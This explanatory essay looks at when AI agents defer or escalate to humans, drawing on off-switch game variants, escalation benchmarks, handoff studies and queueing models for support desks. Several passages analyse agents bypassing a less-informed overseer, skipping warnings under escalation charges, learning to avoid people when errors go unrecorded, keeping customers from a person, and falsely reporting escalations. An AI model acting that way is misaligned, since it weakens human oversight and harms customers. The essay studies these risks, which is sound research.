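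REVOIR improved scores only modestly on ambiguous questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, a small Llama model scored 0.49 when it answered immediately and between 0.54 and 0.55 with REVOIR, depending on the word budget. REVOIR asked 1.9 questions at its smallest budget and up to 5.6 at others. An ordinary reasoning prompt also reached 0.54, but it asked 3.8 questions. Even an assistant that saw the correct answer in advance scored only 0.62, so there was little room to improve.

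REVOIR also asked fewer questions when the user could correct its mistakes. At the largest word budget, it asked 5.6 questions per conversation when its first answer was final. When the simulated user could correct a wrong answer, it asked 2.6 and received 1.3 corrections, with a similar score. The other methods in this comparison asked more questions when corrections were possible. A refund agent using the same calculation would ask fewer questions about a payment the shop can easily reverse than about one it can't.

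The larger gains came in a simulated kitchen, where the assistant cooks for someone with unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also scored about 6 points higher than an assistant that always asked, but only when it had examples of other users' preferences. Without them, it matched that assistant while asking an eleventh as many questions.

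In the kitchen experiment, each question carried a penalty of only 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference is worth 1. The penalty therefore had hardly any effect, and REVOIR asked little mainly because it estimated that more answers would change little. The off-switch game predicts this behavior for a machine that has learned most of what it needs.

There are two reasons not to treat REVOIR as evidence that language models defer by themselves. First, a program that calls the model many times compares asking with acting. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues left the decision to GPT-5.4-mini and raised its reasoning effort above the low setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers didn't consistently improve. Second, REVOIR makes the final decision itself, so, like the booking assistant in Neth's hotel example, it can value an answer without deferring to it.

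Language models also played the users. Nine human annotators checked the simulated users' decisions to accept or reject answers, and agreed with 64 of 71 acceptances but only 8 of 18 rejections. The simulated users were therefore probably harder to please than people would be, which may exaggerate the benefit of clarifying.

### Silence without a charge

A model can fail to ask even when there is no penalty for asking. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) had experts remove or obscure three to five necessary facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. For example, an agent might have to find the number of "quick pit stops" in a database without a definition of "quick". The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who supplied a missing fact only if asked about it.

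Four leading models from early 2026 solved 86 to 91 percent of the database tasks within three attempts when they had all the facts, but only 5 to 39 percent when they had to ask for what was missing. On the programming tasks, success fell from 67 to 85 percent to between 1 and 9 percent. These success rates included no penalty for extra questions, so a penalty for escalating can't explain why the models asked so little.

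Part of the problem was that the models didn't notice the gaps. In the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex resolved 14 percent of the gaps and Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61 percent. When Claude could read only the task description and not explore the database, it resolved 11 percent, because most gaps became apparent only during the work. An agent that doesn't know a fact is missing has no reason to lower its estimate of being right, so that estimate will pass almost any threshold for acting, and making it easier to ask wouldn't help much.

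Trinh and colleagues then trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward based on the share of its questions that addressed a real gap and the share of gaps it resolved. The reward is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either share is low. An agent that resolves 80 percent of the gaps but asks 50 questions to do so, 8 percent of them relevant, scores 14.5 percent. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training in one of the two domains also helped in the other.

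Under this reward, only irrelevant questions lower the first share, whereas a flat escalation penalty applies to every question, including those that prevent an error. The developer must be able to tell afterwards which questions were relevant. Support firms could sometimes do this by having employees mark which escalations needed their help.

### Tests on support conversations

Newer models sometimes escalate customer service cases unnecessarily. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on service cases with written policies. A language model played customers with different manners while the facts of each case stayed the same. On 132 cases, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 94.7 percent of conversations with customers who doubted themselves, but in 72.0 percent with customers who asked for reasons. Deng and colleagues attribute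 some of the failures to unnecessary escalation prompted by requests for reasons.

In one case the customer was entitled to have a service restored. Seventeen of the 20 models restored it correctly and then transferred the customer to a manager, although the policy was to close the case. The transfer makes little sense in terms of the threshold, because the manager had nothing left to decide. A request for reasons should lead to an escalation only if it reveals that the agent may be wrong or that an error would be worse than it seemed.

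The comparison doesn't isolate that trait, since each simulated customer had several and could take the conversation in a different direction. Still, a firm that sees many escalations can't assume that its agent is carefully tracking its own uncertainty. If the agent is reacting to the customer's tone, a higher charge for escalating might remove needless transfers, but it would also discourage necessary ones.

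An agent with a narrower job can do well. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes a regulated business's triage agent, which asks customers about their problem and routes them to the right place. More than 90 percent of its handoffs were appropriate (precision), and it handed off more than 90 percent of the cases that needed it (recall).

Such figures depend on how the test scores a handoff. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) gives its language-model judge a separate verdict, "appropriately transferred", so that a correct handoff doesn't count as a failure to solve the problem. If the agent has no transfer tool, the judge treats the announcement of a transfer as part of the conversation, not as a false claim. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* is stricter. In one task, a user asks the agent to escalate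 a ticket by raising its priority, adding a note and alerting colleagues. The system blocks all three steps, and the agent fails if it reports that it escalated the ticket. The stricter rule seems better for measuring oversight, because a customer who believes a person has the case may stop looking for help.

The timing of a handoff also matters. Wang and colleagues found that the frustrated Taobao customers who reached a person late had a repeat-contact rate 6 percentage points higher than customers in fully human chats. A test that checks only whether the agent handed off would score an early transfer the same as one made after the customer had lost patience.

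## When the person knows less than the agent

The human in the original off-switch game knows exactly what the proposed action is worth to her. An employee who receives a support case often knows less about it than the agent, which has just talked to the customer. Someone supervising a more capable machine may be in the same position, because the machine has read code or inspected a site that she hasn't. An overseer who lacks information, unlike one who errs at random, makes mistakes that a machine can predict and plan around.

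### The File Deletion Game

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the human and the machine different information about the same action. In the main example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant's code for the job is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which.

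The assistant can run the code at once, ask the user whether to run it, or drop the plan. Asking is free, both share the same payoff, and the user reasons perfectly. But she can only answer yes or no, and the assistant can't tell her what kind of code it has. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
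| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, whereas legacy code on the newer one simply fails to delete the files.

Suppose the assistant always asks. On version 1.0, the user faces +3 or −5 with equal probability, an average of −1, so she says no. On version 2.0, she faces −1 or +5, an average of 2, so she says yes. The code runs only on version 2.0, so the average payoff over the four equally likely cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

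The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user gives the same answers as before, and the answers about modern code are always right. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that no other plan does as well.

Calculating the incentive to wait, Δ, separately for each kind of code shows why. For modern code, running it is worth 0 on average and asking is worth 2.5, so Δ is 2.5. For legacy code, running it is worth 1 and asking is worth −0.5, because the user refuses when the code would work and approves when it would fail, so Δ is −1.5. In the original game, Δ is never negative if the human chooses well. Here the user chooses as well as anyone could with her information, but Δ is still negative for legacy code, so the assistant should bypass her.

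If the assistant could tell her in one line which code it has, she would approve legacy code on version 1.0 and refuse it on version 2.0. Asking about legacy code would then be worth 1.5, and Δ would be 0.5 instead of −1.5. Always asking would yield (3 + 5)/4 = 2, the most the pair can get. The paper shows more generally that if the machine can pass on everything it has observed, always deferring is among the best plans.

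### More knowledge and fewer questions

Garber and colleagues also prove that if the human has all the relevant information the machine has observed, the machine can always defer without loss, as in the original game. They show that the machine never needs to ask in the reverse case, where it has all the relevant information the human has observed.

A support agent that can read every record the employee can read comes close to the second situation. If escalating carries any penalty, the agent should then never escalate. But the theorem assumes that both sides reason perfectly. An employee may judge the same file better than the agent does, and may also remember a phone call that nobody wrote down.

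Between these extremes, a machine does not always ask a better-informed person more often, as a variant of the game shows. In this variant, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or type B, with all six combinations equally likely.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user sees only the first digit of the version number, she can't tell 1.0 from 1.1. Running the code has a negative average payoff across those two versions, so she refuses on both and approves on 2.0. The assistant's best response is to ask every time, which gives an average payoff of 1.

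If the user sees the whole number, she can refuse on 1.0 and approve on 1.1. Those answers are right for code B but wrong for code A, where she did better without the extra digit. The assistant now asks only about code B and runs code A on its own, and the average payoff rises to 1.33.

Withholding information from the machine can also backfire. In another of the paper's examples, an assistant offers to fix a programmer's bugs. It always helps a novice, but it harms an expert's code unless there are many bugs. If the assistant can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it asks first when there are few or some and acts alone when there are many. If it can't distinguish some from many, it acts alone in both cases because acting is good on average. It therefore asks less often, and the average payoff falls from 1.83 to 1.67.

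Letting the machine send more messages never lowers the payoff of the best plan, but it can reduce deference. Garber and colleagues construct a game with three kinds of case that only the machine can tell apart. With no messages, the machine always asks. With two possible messages, it labels two kinds of case for the human and handles the third alone, and that third kind can make up almost all cases. With three messages, it can label everything and goes back to always asking. Under the paper's payoffs, a plan that always asks does equally well with two messages, but raising one payoff slightly breaks the tie, so the result stands. In some games, a machine also asks less when the human can tell it less.

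In all these examples, the machine raises the human's payoff by skipping a question. Garber and colleagues are still concerned because a payoff function may leave out things people care about, and a machine that maximises it may then fail to consult them about those things. They leave open how often such situations arise in practice.

In both versions of the file game, the user would also give the same answers whether or not she considered what the question implied about the code. A person who ignores such implications can even end up worse off with better information, because she uses that information without allowing for what the machine knows.

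### A question that works as a warning

In Tong's warehouse example, by contrast, the operator's decision depends on what she infers from the question, because she can't see the failing shelf bracket that the robot's sensors have detected. For an operator who puts safety first, the planned grasp is worth an average of +430 if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is failing, mainly because the whole stack then has a 70 percent chance of toppling.

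Before she hears from the robot, the operator puts the chance of a bad bracket at 30 percent. The grasp's expected value to her is 0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = +49, so she would allow it. She would stop it only if she thought that chance was above 430/1,270, or about 34 percent.

Suppose she treats the robot's question as routine and keeps her estimate at 30 percent. She then approves the grasp, with the same expected loss of 840 as if the robot had not asked, and the question adds another 100. The robot shares her payoff, so it does not ask, and it would make the same choice if asking added any amount above zero.

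Now suppose the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a danger. The question raises her estimate of the chance that the bracket is bad from 30 to 100 percent. She then stops the grasp unless she puts speed first, which the robot thinks is as likely as not. Asking about a bad bracket therefore gains 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 on average. Since 30 percent of brackets are bad, the average gain over all grasps is 0.30 × 320 = 96. The sensors, the operator's preferences and the 100 deducted for asking are the same in both cases.

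The failure depends partly on the robot in the model being unable to drop the plan by itself. If it could, dropping the plan would be better than going ahead silently unless a speed-minded operator gained more than 840 from the dangerous grasp. Tong's coding example has the same restriction, since the agent can only proceed or ask. That agent has found a hidden bug that its own proposed change would expose, and its supervisor is a chief executive with no technical background.

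Over repeated rounds, the operator may learn from accidents, and with these numbers a single grasp is enough. Even the mildest result of a bad bracket, a normal pick followed by some instability, is twice as likely with a bad bracket as with a sound one. Seeing it raises her estimate of the chance that the bracket is bad from 30 to 46 percent, above the 34 percent at which she starts stopping grasps. But learning this way has an expected cost of 840.

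The robot can instead ask even though she will approve the first time. Asking loses it 100 and the first grasp still goes ahead, but she takes the question into account from the next round on. Tong proves that this beats never asking if the probability that the operator would want a dangerous grasp stopped is above the one-round threshold divided by the discount factor (the weight of the next round relative to the present one). With a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold rises only from 0.12 to 0.13. The proof assumes that the operator already knows the robot asks only when there is danger and acts on this one round late. It doesn't explain how she learns this.

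A warning also stops working if the robot asks too often. Suppose it asks about every bad bracket and some sound ones. By Tong's numbers, bad brackets are so common that the operator should keep stopping grasps unless the robot asks about more than 84 percent of the sound ones. If only 5 percent of brackets were bad, that limit would fall to about 10 percent. Above the limit, she should approve everything again, and the robot would have no reason to ask.

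An escalation charge therefore has a benefit that the earlier calculations left out, because discouraging routine questions makes the remaining ones more believable. Tong suggests either keeping questions rare or designing the interface so that people recognise a question as a warning. The second option seems better for a support desk, since an agent can state why it is escalating and nobody has to discourage escalation.

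### An employee who sees only the file

In the blender case, paying a refund that was due had a value of 10, paying one that was not due had a value of −50, and escalating had a value of −5. Suppose the customer's account of the damage changed during the chat, and the agent is now 70 percent sure that the refund is due. The employee receives the order file but not the chat. Nine in ten requests that look like this on file are honest, so paying seems to her to be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, and she pays.

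| What happens | Expected value |
|---|---|
| The agent pays | −8 |
| The agent declines | 0 |
| The agent escalates, and the employee pays on the strength of the file | −13 |
| The agent escalates, and the employee reads the chat and settles the question | 2 |

If the agent expects the employee to see only the file, it does best to decline the refund. Seven in ten such customers then lose a refund they were owed. Because a support agent can refuse refunds without approval, an overseer who approves everything may lead to wrongful refusals rather than the harmful actions in the warehouse. The shop would see few escalations and few unwarranted refunds, and might conclude that the agent was doing well.

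Missing history can also make the employee slower, so escalating costs more as well as being less valuable. Suppose the error costs 40 dollars, as before, and an employee with the history spends 6 dollars' worth of time and is right 95 percent of the time, while without it she spends 9 dollars' worth and is right 85 percent of the time. The escalation threshold, q − c/w, drops from 0.80 to about 0.63.

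When an agent is 70 percent sure, answering has an expected cost of 12 dollars. Escalating costs 8 dollars if the employee receives the history and 15 if not, so the agent should escalate only when the employee will receive it. A firm whose agent escalates too little could therefore check what its employees receive before changing the escalation charge.

### What researchers have measured

The figures in these two examples are invented. There seems to be no published measurement of how much worse support staff decide when they lack a case's history. *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2023), a review of how researchers test such systems, recommends also evaluating the experience of the staff who take over from them. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) looks at Microsoft Copilot Studio, Intercom's Fin and Salesforce's Agentforce. All three products can pass the conversation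 or a summary of it to the employee, but their documentation gives no evidence that the employee then understands the case.

The Taobao experiment doesn't fill the gap either. The Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* describes a 17-day trial that randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise AI chats alongside their other work and 345 to a group in which people handled everything. That comparison can't separate the effect of what a worker knew about the earlier chat from the other effects of taking over from an AI.

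KC and Budathoki (2026) measured the effect of lost context in handoffs from one AI model to another. In *Handoff Debt*, they interrupted a coding agent at 181 points in 75 tasks and had another agent continue from the same files. Successors that also got the full record of earlier work needed 57 to 59 percent fewer steps at the median than those given only the files, and successors that got written notes needed 20 to 46 percent fewer. The full record raised the share of solved tasks by 6 to 15 percentage points, while the notes made a statistically clear difference to that share for only one of the three successor models. In the support threshold, missing history therefore mostly raised c and had less effect on q.

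Successors without history needed the most steps when the first agent had tried a fix that failed and then changed something else. They could see the changed file but not what had gone wrong. An employee who takes over after a support agent's first remedy has failed is in a similar position.

*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to customer service. More than half of its 739 continuation tasks use a simulated order service. In some, the first model has already updated a delivery address, and the next must recognise this and not repeat the update. The researchers compared handing over structured notes with handing over the last part of the transcript, cut to the same length. Across all the tasks, each of the six models tested met every requirement more often with the notes. For GPT-5.4, the share of tasks rose from 44.7 to 52.1 percent,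 and to 57.9 percent with the complete history. One of the six still had a lower average score with the notes.

A complete history can also do harm. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) had a cheap coding model start a task and a stronger model from the same family take over. With the full history, the stronger model recovered only 47 percent of the quality gap between the two models in the Claude family and 36 percent in the GPT family. With the changed files but no history, it recovered 64 and 84 percent. For the Claude pair, discarding the cheap model's work and starting again was even better, solving 79 percent of tasks at $0.90 each, compared with 69 percent at $1.61 when continuing with the full history.

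The direction of the handoff mattered, because removing the history made results worse when the stronger model started and the weaker one finished. Inherited reasoning seems to help when it is better than what the receiver would have produced. Otherwise, it may lead the receiver to repeat the sender's mistakes. KC and Budathoki found that the full record helped in all their comparisons, possibly because they did not test a handoff to a much stronger model.

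An employee who takes over a case the agent couldn't handle resembles the stronger model, but she can't just start again from the files. Much of what she needs exists only in the chat, so the handoff should always include what the customer said and what the agent changed. It is harder to decide whether to include the agent's view. That view may mislead her, but in a case like the altered story about the blender, she needs to know what the agent suspects to recognize the escalation as a warning. A firm could test whether including the agent's view helps by leaving it out of a random half of its handoff notes and comparing how often employees decide correctly.

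## When many agents share one person's attention

The examples so far have had one agent and one person, and the burden of asking hasn't depended on who else is waiting. A support desk has few employees and runs many conversations at once. While an employee handles one case, other customers wait, so the burden of an escalation depends on what the other agents are doing.

### Searching, working and asking

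In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang and colleagues (not the team that studied Taobao) model a manager with several agents, each handling one purchase and missing one fact, such as the longest delivery time the manager will accept. In each period, an agent can search old orders for the fact or do work that doesn't depend on it, and it can also send the manager a question. The manager is available only at random periods and answers at most one question at a time. An agent can keep searching while its question waits, and it withdraws the question if it finds the fact.

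A central program makes all the choices, with the goal of keeping the total cost low. Each unfinished task adds a delay cost in every period, and each search adds a cost too. Submitting a question adds a fee that represents the interruption, and there is a further fee when the manager answers.

For a single agent that only has to find the missing fact, the best policy has two thresholds: the number of failed searches after which it asks, and the number after which it stops searching while it waits for an answer. In the paper's example, delay costs 1 per period, a search costs 0.1 and an answer costs 1, and the manager is available half the time. There is a 60 percent chance that the fact is in the records, and if it is, each search has a 50 percent chance of finding it. The last column of the table follows from these figures.

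| Fee for submitting a question | Failed searches before asking | Share of tasks in which the agent asks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 or less | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 1 | 70% |
| 8 | 3 | 48% |
| 60 | 6 | 41% |

In the last row, one more search before asking costs 1.1, which is 0.1 for the search and 1 for the extra period of delay. If the search succeeds, it saves the fee of 60 and the 3 that an answer would have cost in waiting and the manager's time. After five failures, the next search has a 2.2 percent chance of success and is worth about 1.4, so the agent searches again. After six, the chance falls to 1.1 percent and the search is worth only 0.7, so the agent asks. Once the agent has submitted the question, the fee no longer affects its decision, and it stops searching after five failures.

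Raising the fee from 8 to 60 prevents few questions and mostly adds delay, because 40 percent of the facts aren't in the records. A support agent could respond much worse to such a fee, by guessing. This model leaves that out, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Its agents never act on a guess, so a high fee can't lead to a wrong answer.

The model is also a reason not to judge agents by how rarely they ask. An agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, since the manager may answer while it works. In one of the paper's examples, adding one unit of work raises the manager's chance of having to answer from 50 to 75 percent. In another, letting an agent withdraw its question also makes the manager more likely to have to answer, but lowers the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55.

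### Why each agent can't decide alone

Wang and colleagues prove that if each question gets a score based only on its own task, and the manager answers the question with the highest score, no scoring rule is always optimal. Their counterexample has three tasks and a manager who is always available. Task A is urgent, and the fact it needs is probably in the records. Task B is less urgent, and the fact it needs is probably not there. Task C is the least urgent, and only the manager can supply the fact it needs.

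| Tasks | Total cost if the manager answers A first | Total cost if the manager answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

When only A and B are waiting, the manager should answer A first because its task is urgent. When C joins, answering A first would probably leave both B and C waiting. The manager should instead answer B while A searches, because A will probably find the fact it needs on its own, leaving the manager free for C. A and B haven't changed, so a score calculated from each task alone would rank them the same way in both cases and be wrong in one.

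Finding the best plan for many tasks takes too much computation, so Wang and colleagues approximate it by considering tasks in pairs. For each pair, they calculate the extra penalty when the two tasks share one person instead of having one each. Suppose two tasks both need an answer, the delay penalty is 4 per period for one and 1 for the other, and the manager is available half the time. The less urgent task goes second and waits two extra periods on average, so the extra penalty is 2. The policy estimates the total future penalty by adding the extra penalties for all pairs to the penalty for each task on its own. In each period, it takes the step with the lowest estimated total.

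In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the pairwise policy cost 0.07 percent more than the optimum on average and 1.87 percent more in the worst case. It cost 18 percent less than always asking, 29 percent less than searching once before asking, and 31 percent less than asking in random order. A version that ignored the sharing of the manager's attention did almost as well in these small sets, so most of that saving comes from weighing searches against questions. The pairwise policy's advantage over that version was 1.1 percent on average but reached 12.1 percent in a separate test with 48 tasks, where it also asked the manager roughly five fewer questions.

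Wang and colleagues also had a language model make the purchases, with a scripted manager. When the manager was available a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, the pairwise policy saved 11.2 percent compared with the version that ignores sharing. That figure averages widely varying results from only ten sets of tasks, though it is close to the 9.4 percent their model predicts. When the manager was always available and searching was expensive, the two policies cost the same.

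### A charge that rises with the queue

By the same reasoning, a support desk's escalation charge should depend on the length of the queue. The charge derived here starts from the earlier figure of 6 dollars for an employee's time. Suppose one employee spends 15 minutes on each case, and every 15 minutes that a customer waits costs the shop 1 dollar in goodwill. If the employee is about to start on a queue of n cases and no more arrive, one extra escalation adds n dollars of waiting. A new customer at the back waits for all n cases, while one placed at the front makes each of the n others wait 15 minutes longer. The charge should therefore be 6 + n dollars.

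| Other cases waiting | Right charge | Escalation threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6 | 0.85 |
| 2 | $8 | 0.80 |
| 6 | $12 | 0.70 |
| 10 | $16 | 0.60 |

Suppose an agent is 75 percent sure of its answer to a case, so answering has an expected cost of 10 dollars. When two cases are waiting, escalating costs 8 dollars, so the agent should escalate. When six are waiting, escalating costs 12 dollars, so it should answer the same case itself.

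Wang and colleagues' pairwise prices lead to the same charge. When all tasks are equally urgent and the employee is always available, each pair of tasks has a price equal to one period's delay. A new question forms a pair with each of the n already waiting, so its charge is n periods' delay. The charge should be higher if more cases keep arriving. If they take up half of the employee's time, the queue clears half as fast and the extra waiting at least doubles.

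A fixed charge is wrong on most days. If the agent's confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1, charging 6 dollars when the right charge is 12 wastes 45 cents per case. Charging 12 when the queue is empty wastes the same amount. Overestimating how busy people are can therefore be as harmful as ignoring it. When Wang and colleagues based their policy on too low an estimate of how often the manager was available, it did slightly worse than the version that doesn't account for sharing.

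Training can't easily give an agent a penalty for escalating that changes by the hour unless the agent also sees the length of the queue. It is simpler to set the threshold outside the model. OpenTable can do this when staff are short, though Wang and colleagues, who report its adjustable thresholds, don't say how far it moves them. Salesforce's *OpenTable dishes out faster restaurant and diner help with Agentforce* puts the load at about 11,000 conversations a week. During business hours, the agent for diners transfers people to an employee, and at night it takes their details and opens a case for the next day. Some firms will have less freedom to adjust their thresholds, because the law can limit how long a customer waits for a person.

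### Gatekeepers who treat or refer

Economists studied this kind of decision long before software agents could make it. In *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services*, Shumsky and Pinker (2003) consider a worker, the gatekeeper, who diagnoses each customer's problem and then tries to solve it or refers the customer to a specialist. The more complex the problem, the less likely the gatekeeper is to solve it. The firm can work out the best referral rate, but only the gatekeeper knows how hard each case is and how able they are to solve it.

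Their main result on incentives is that bonuses based only on referral rates don't always produce the best outcome for the firm, which may also need to reward the number of customers served. An invented example shows one way this can happen. A gatekeeper has 80 easy cases that take 5 minutes each to treat and 20 hard cases that take 20 minutes each. Referring the 20 hard cases leaves 400 minutes of work, and referring 20 easy ones leaves 700. The referral rate is 20 percent either way, so a bonus based on that rate rewards both choices equally. Adding a bonus for the number of customers served gives the gatekeeper a reason to refer the hard cases.

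A firm that judges its support agent by containment has the same problem, since the share of escalated conversations doesn't show whether the agent escalated the right ones. Shumsky and Pinker show that even when gatekeepers differ in ability, the firm may still get the best result by offering either two contracts that separate the types or one that suits both. Language models differ widely too, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found, so a firm may need a separate charge for each.

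*Staffing and routing in a two-tier call centre* (Hasija, Pinker and Shumsky, 2005) accounts for the costs of staffing and waiting, and finds that when waiting is expensive, customers should go straight to the experts unless the gatekeepers are highly skilled. This suggests that a firm under pressure should rely more on its agent only if the agent can help most customers without escalating.

Human gatekeepers often refer more cases when they are busy. *Gatekeeping under Congestion* (Freeman, Robinson and Scholtes, 2017) found that in a British emergency department, each standard deviation of extra crowding raised avoidable hospital admissions by 7.7 percent. It also found weaker evidence that wrongful discharges fell by 3.3 percent. The doctors were on salaries and apparently considered sending a sick patient home the worse mistake. When they had less time to be sure, they admitted more people,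 which put extra pressure on the wards.

Hathaway, Kagan and Dada (2021), in *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma*, studied people who were penalised for transferring customers. After a bank introduced a scorecard that linked call-centre workers' transfers to their bonuses and shifts, the median transfer rate for one type of call fell from 13.6 to 8.9 percent. The bank had no comparison group, but Hathaway and colleagues also ran laboratory experiments. Participants transferred more when customers were waiting, and they made no systematic error in doing so. When transferring cost them money, however, they transferred less than the charge justified.

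In both studies, the pressure was on the gatekeeper, and referring a case freed time for the next. A software agent has little such pressure, because the firm can run another copy. The remaining pressure comes from the employee's queue, and a charge based on that queue pushes towards fewer escalations. Earlier hospital research cited by Freeman and colleagues found something similar when the specialists were busy. Staff in full intensive care units blocked admissions and discharged patients early, and more patients had to be readmitted.

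### When many agents fail at once

A charge that rises as the queue grows can discourage agents from asking for help when people most need to hear from them. This is an inference from the models, and none of these studies tests it with failing agents.

Suppose a support desk has 100 conversations open and nobody waiting for an employee. The agents are normally right 95 percent of the time, so they rarely escalate. Then someone publishes a help article with the wrong refund rules. The agents notice that their sources conflict, and their probability of being right drops to 70 percent. Each answer now costs 12 dollars on average. The first six agents escalate at charges of 6 to 11 dollars, but the seventh would be charged 12, so it has no reason to escalate. The other 94 answer, and about 28 of them are wrong. If six unrelated cases had already been waiting, none of the 100 would have escalated.

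This would be the best use of the employee's time if the 100 problems were unrelated, but they have a single cause that she could remove. If she needs an hour to correct the article, pausing the 94 conversations until then costs 4 dollars each in waiting, and answering them afterwards costs the usual 2 dollars each. The total is 564 dollars instead of 1,128, plus about 50 dollars for her hour and the longer wait of the six customers already in the queue. The charge includes the delay an escalation causes others but not what they gain when it reveals a shared fault.

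The closest published support comes from Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, who model a person checking work drafted by AI. She checks a draft only if its chance of containing an error is above

θ/(κK)

where θ is the cost of her time given the work waiting, κ measures how quickly checking removes errors, and K is the loss from an error she misses. In their example, drafts arrive at the same rate as before but become riskier. They take longer to check and create more work afterwards, so θ triples and the threshold rises from about 11 to 33 percent. She would previously have checked a draft with a 25 percent chance of error, and now lets it through. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that she doesn't have to be tired or careless for this to happen, because skipping the check is the rational choice when her time is scarce.

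Firms can respond to overload without raising the charge. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a maximum workload for each reviewer, above which the system would have to slow down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. Another option is a separate stage for unclear cases. Freeman, Robinson and Scholtes (2021), in *Gatekeeping, Fast and Slow*, studied a hospital unit that took 9.9 percent of emergency patients for longer observation. They estimate that without the unit, unnecessary admissions would have been 14.3 percent higher and wrongful discharges 29.6 percent higher. Sending patients there at random would have made the unit less than half as effective, so such a stage depends on the first gatekeeper recognising doubtful cases.

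A workload limit works badly alongside an escalation penalty that rises with the queue. In the example of the wrong help article, the agents stop escalating once six cases are waiting, so a limit of ten would never take effect. The firm would do better to count every case where an agent's confidence is below the quiet-day threshold of 0.85, whether or not the agent escalates it. That count would jump from a handful to about 100 within minutes, while the queue would stay at six.

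## How a charge for escalation becomes a reason to avoid people

A firm knows about every escalation because an employee has to handle it. It learns of a wrong answer only if the customer complains or comes back, or if a reviewer happens to read the conversation. The thresholds so far depend on the agent's reward reflecting every escalation and error, but it can reflect only those the firm records.

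### Errors that nobody records

Suppose the firm notices a wrong answer with probability d and otherwise scores it as a right one. Answering then has an expected recorded cost of d(1 − p)w, and an agent that learns from the records escalates only if this is more than c. Its escalation threshold becomes

1 − c/(d·w)

This formula and the others in this section are derivations, not published results. With the usual 6 dollars for an escalation (c) and 40 for an error (w), it gives these thresholds:

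| Share of errors the firm notices (d) | Average recorded cost of an error | Learned threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $40 | 0.85 |
| 50% | $20 | 0.70 |
| 25% | $10 | 0.40 |
| 15% | $6 | 0 |

Missing half the errors has the same effect on the agent's choice as doubling the charge for escalation. When the firm notices only a quarter of errors, an agent that is 50 percent sure answers, because answering has an expected recorded cost of 5 dollars and escalating costs 6 dollars. The true expected cost of answering is 20 dollars. When the firm notices 15 percent of errors or less, the agent never escalates, even if its answer is certain to be wrong.

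If the agent's confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1, lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.40 raises the true average cost per case from 5.55 to 9.60 dollars. In the firm's records, the average falls from 5.21 to 4.20 dollars, so a manager who used them to compare two agents, one at each threshold, would pick the worse one.

Some errors are easier to notice than others. In the blender case, a refund paid in error may show up in the accounts, but a customer wrongly refused one may just shop elsewhere. Suppose a wrong payment costs the shop 50 and a wrong refusal costs it 10, but the shop notices 80 percent of wrong payments and only 10 percent of wrong refusals. The average recorded cost is then 40 for a wrong payment and 1 for a wrong refusal. Escalating still costs 5, which is more than the recorded cost of a wrong refusal, so the agent never escalates when it could decline. It pays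 only when it is about 98 percent sure that the refund is due. If the shop noticed every error, the agent would pay when it was more than 90 percent sure and escalate when it was between 50 and 90 percent sure.

Nobody seems to have published a figure for d, but there is reason to expect it to be low. Intercom removes the charge for a resolution if the customer returns to the same conversation. A user of its forum asked, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026). If a customer gives up on the chat and phones the next day, the firm may well count one resolved chat and one unrelated call.

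Satisfaction surveys miss most customers too. In the live test of Stoianov and colleagues' agent, 8.8 percent of customers answered the survey. If badly served customers answer at about that rate, a reward based only on the survey would put d below 0.15, where the agent stops escalating.

A firm that knows d can correct for it by lowering the charge to d·c, which is 1.50 dollars when d is 0.25. With random audits, the firm doesn't need to know d. If reviewers check a random tenth of conversations and the reward deducts 400 dollars for each error they find, an error costs the agent 40 dollars on average, as it should. Such audits take steady work. Over 19 days after launch, assessors at Stoianov and colleagues' company reviewed 13,615 consultations and found errors of some kind in 12 percent.

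### When the customer asks for a person

The same charge often applies both when the agent doubts its answer and chooses to ask an employee and when the customer demands a person. When the agent is in doubt, the charge makes it weigh that doubt against the employee's time, which is what the firm wants. But if a customer demands a person, the agent can avoid the charge only by keeping the customer from reaching one.

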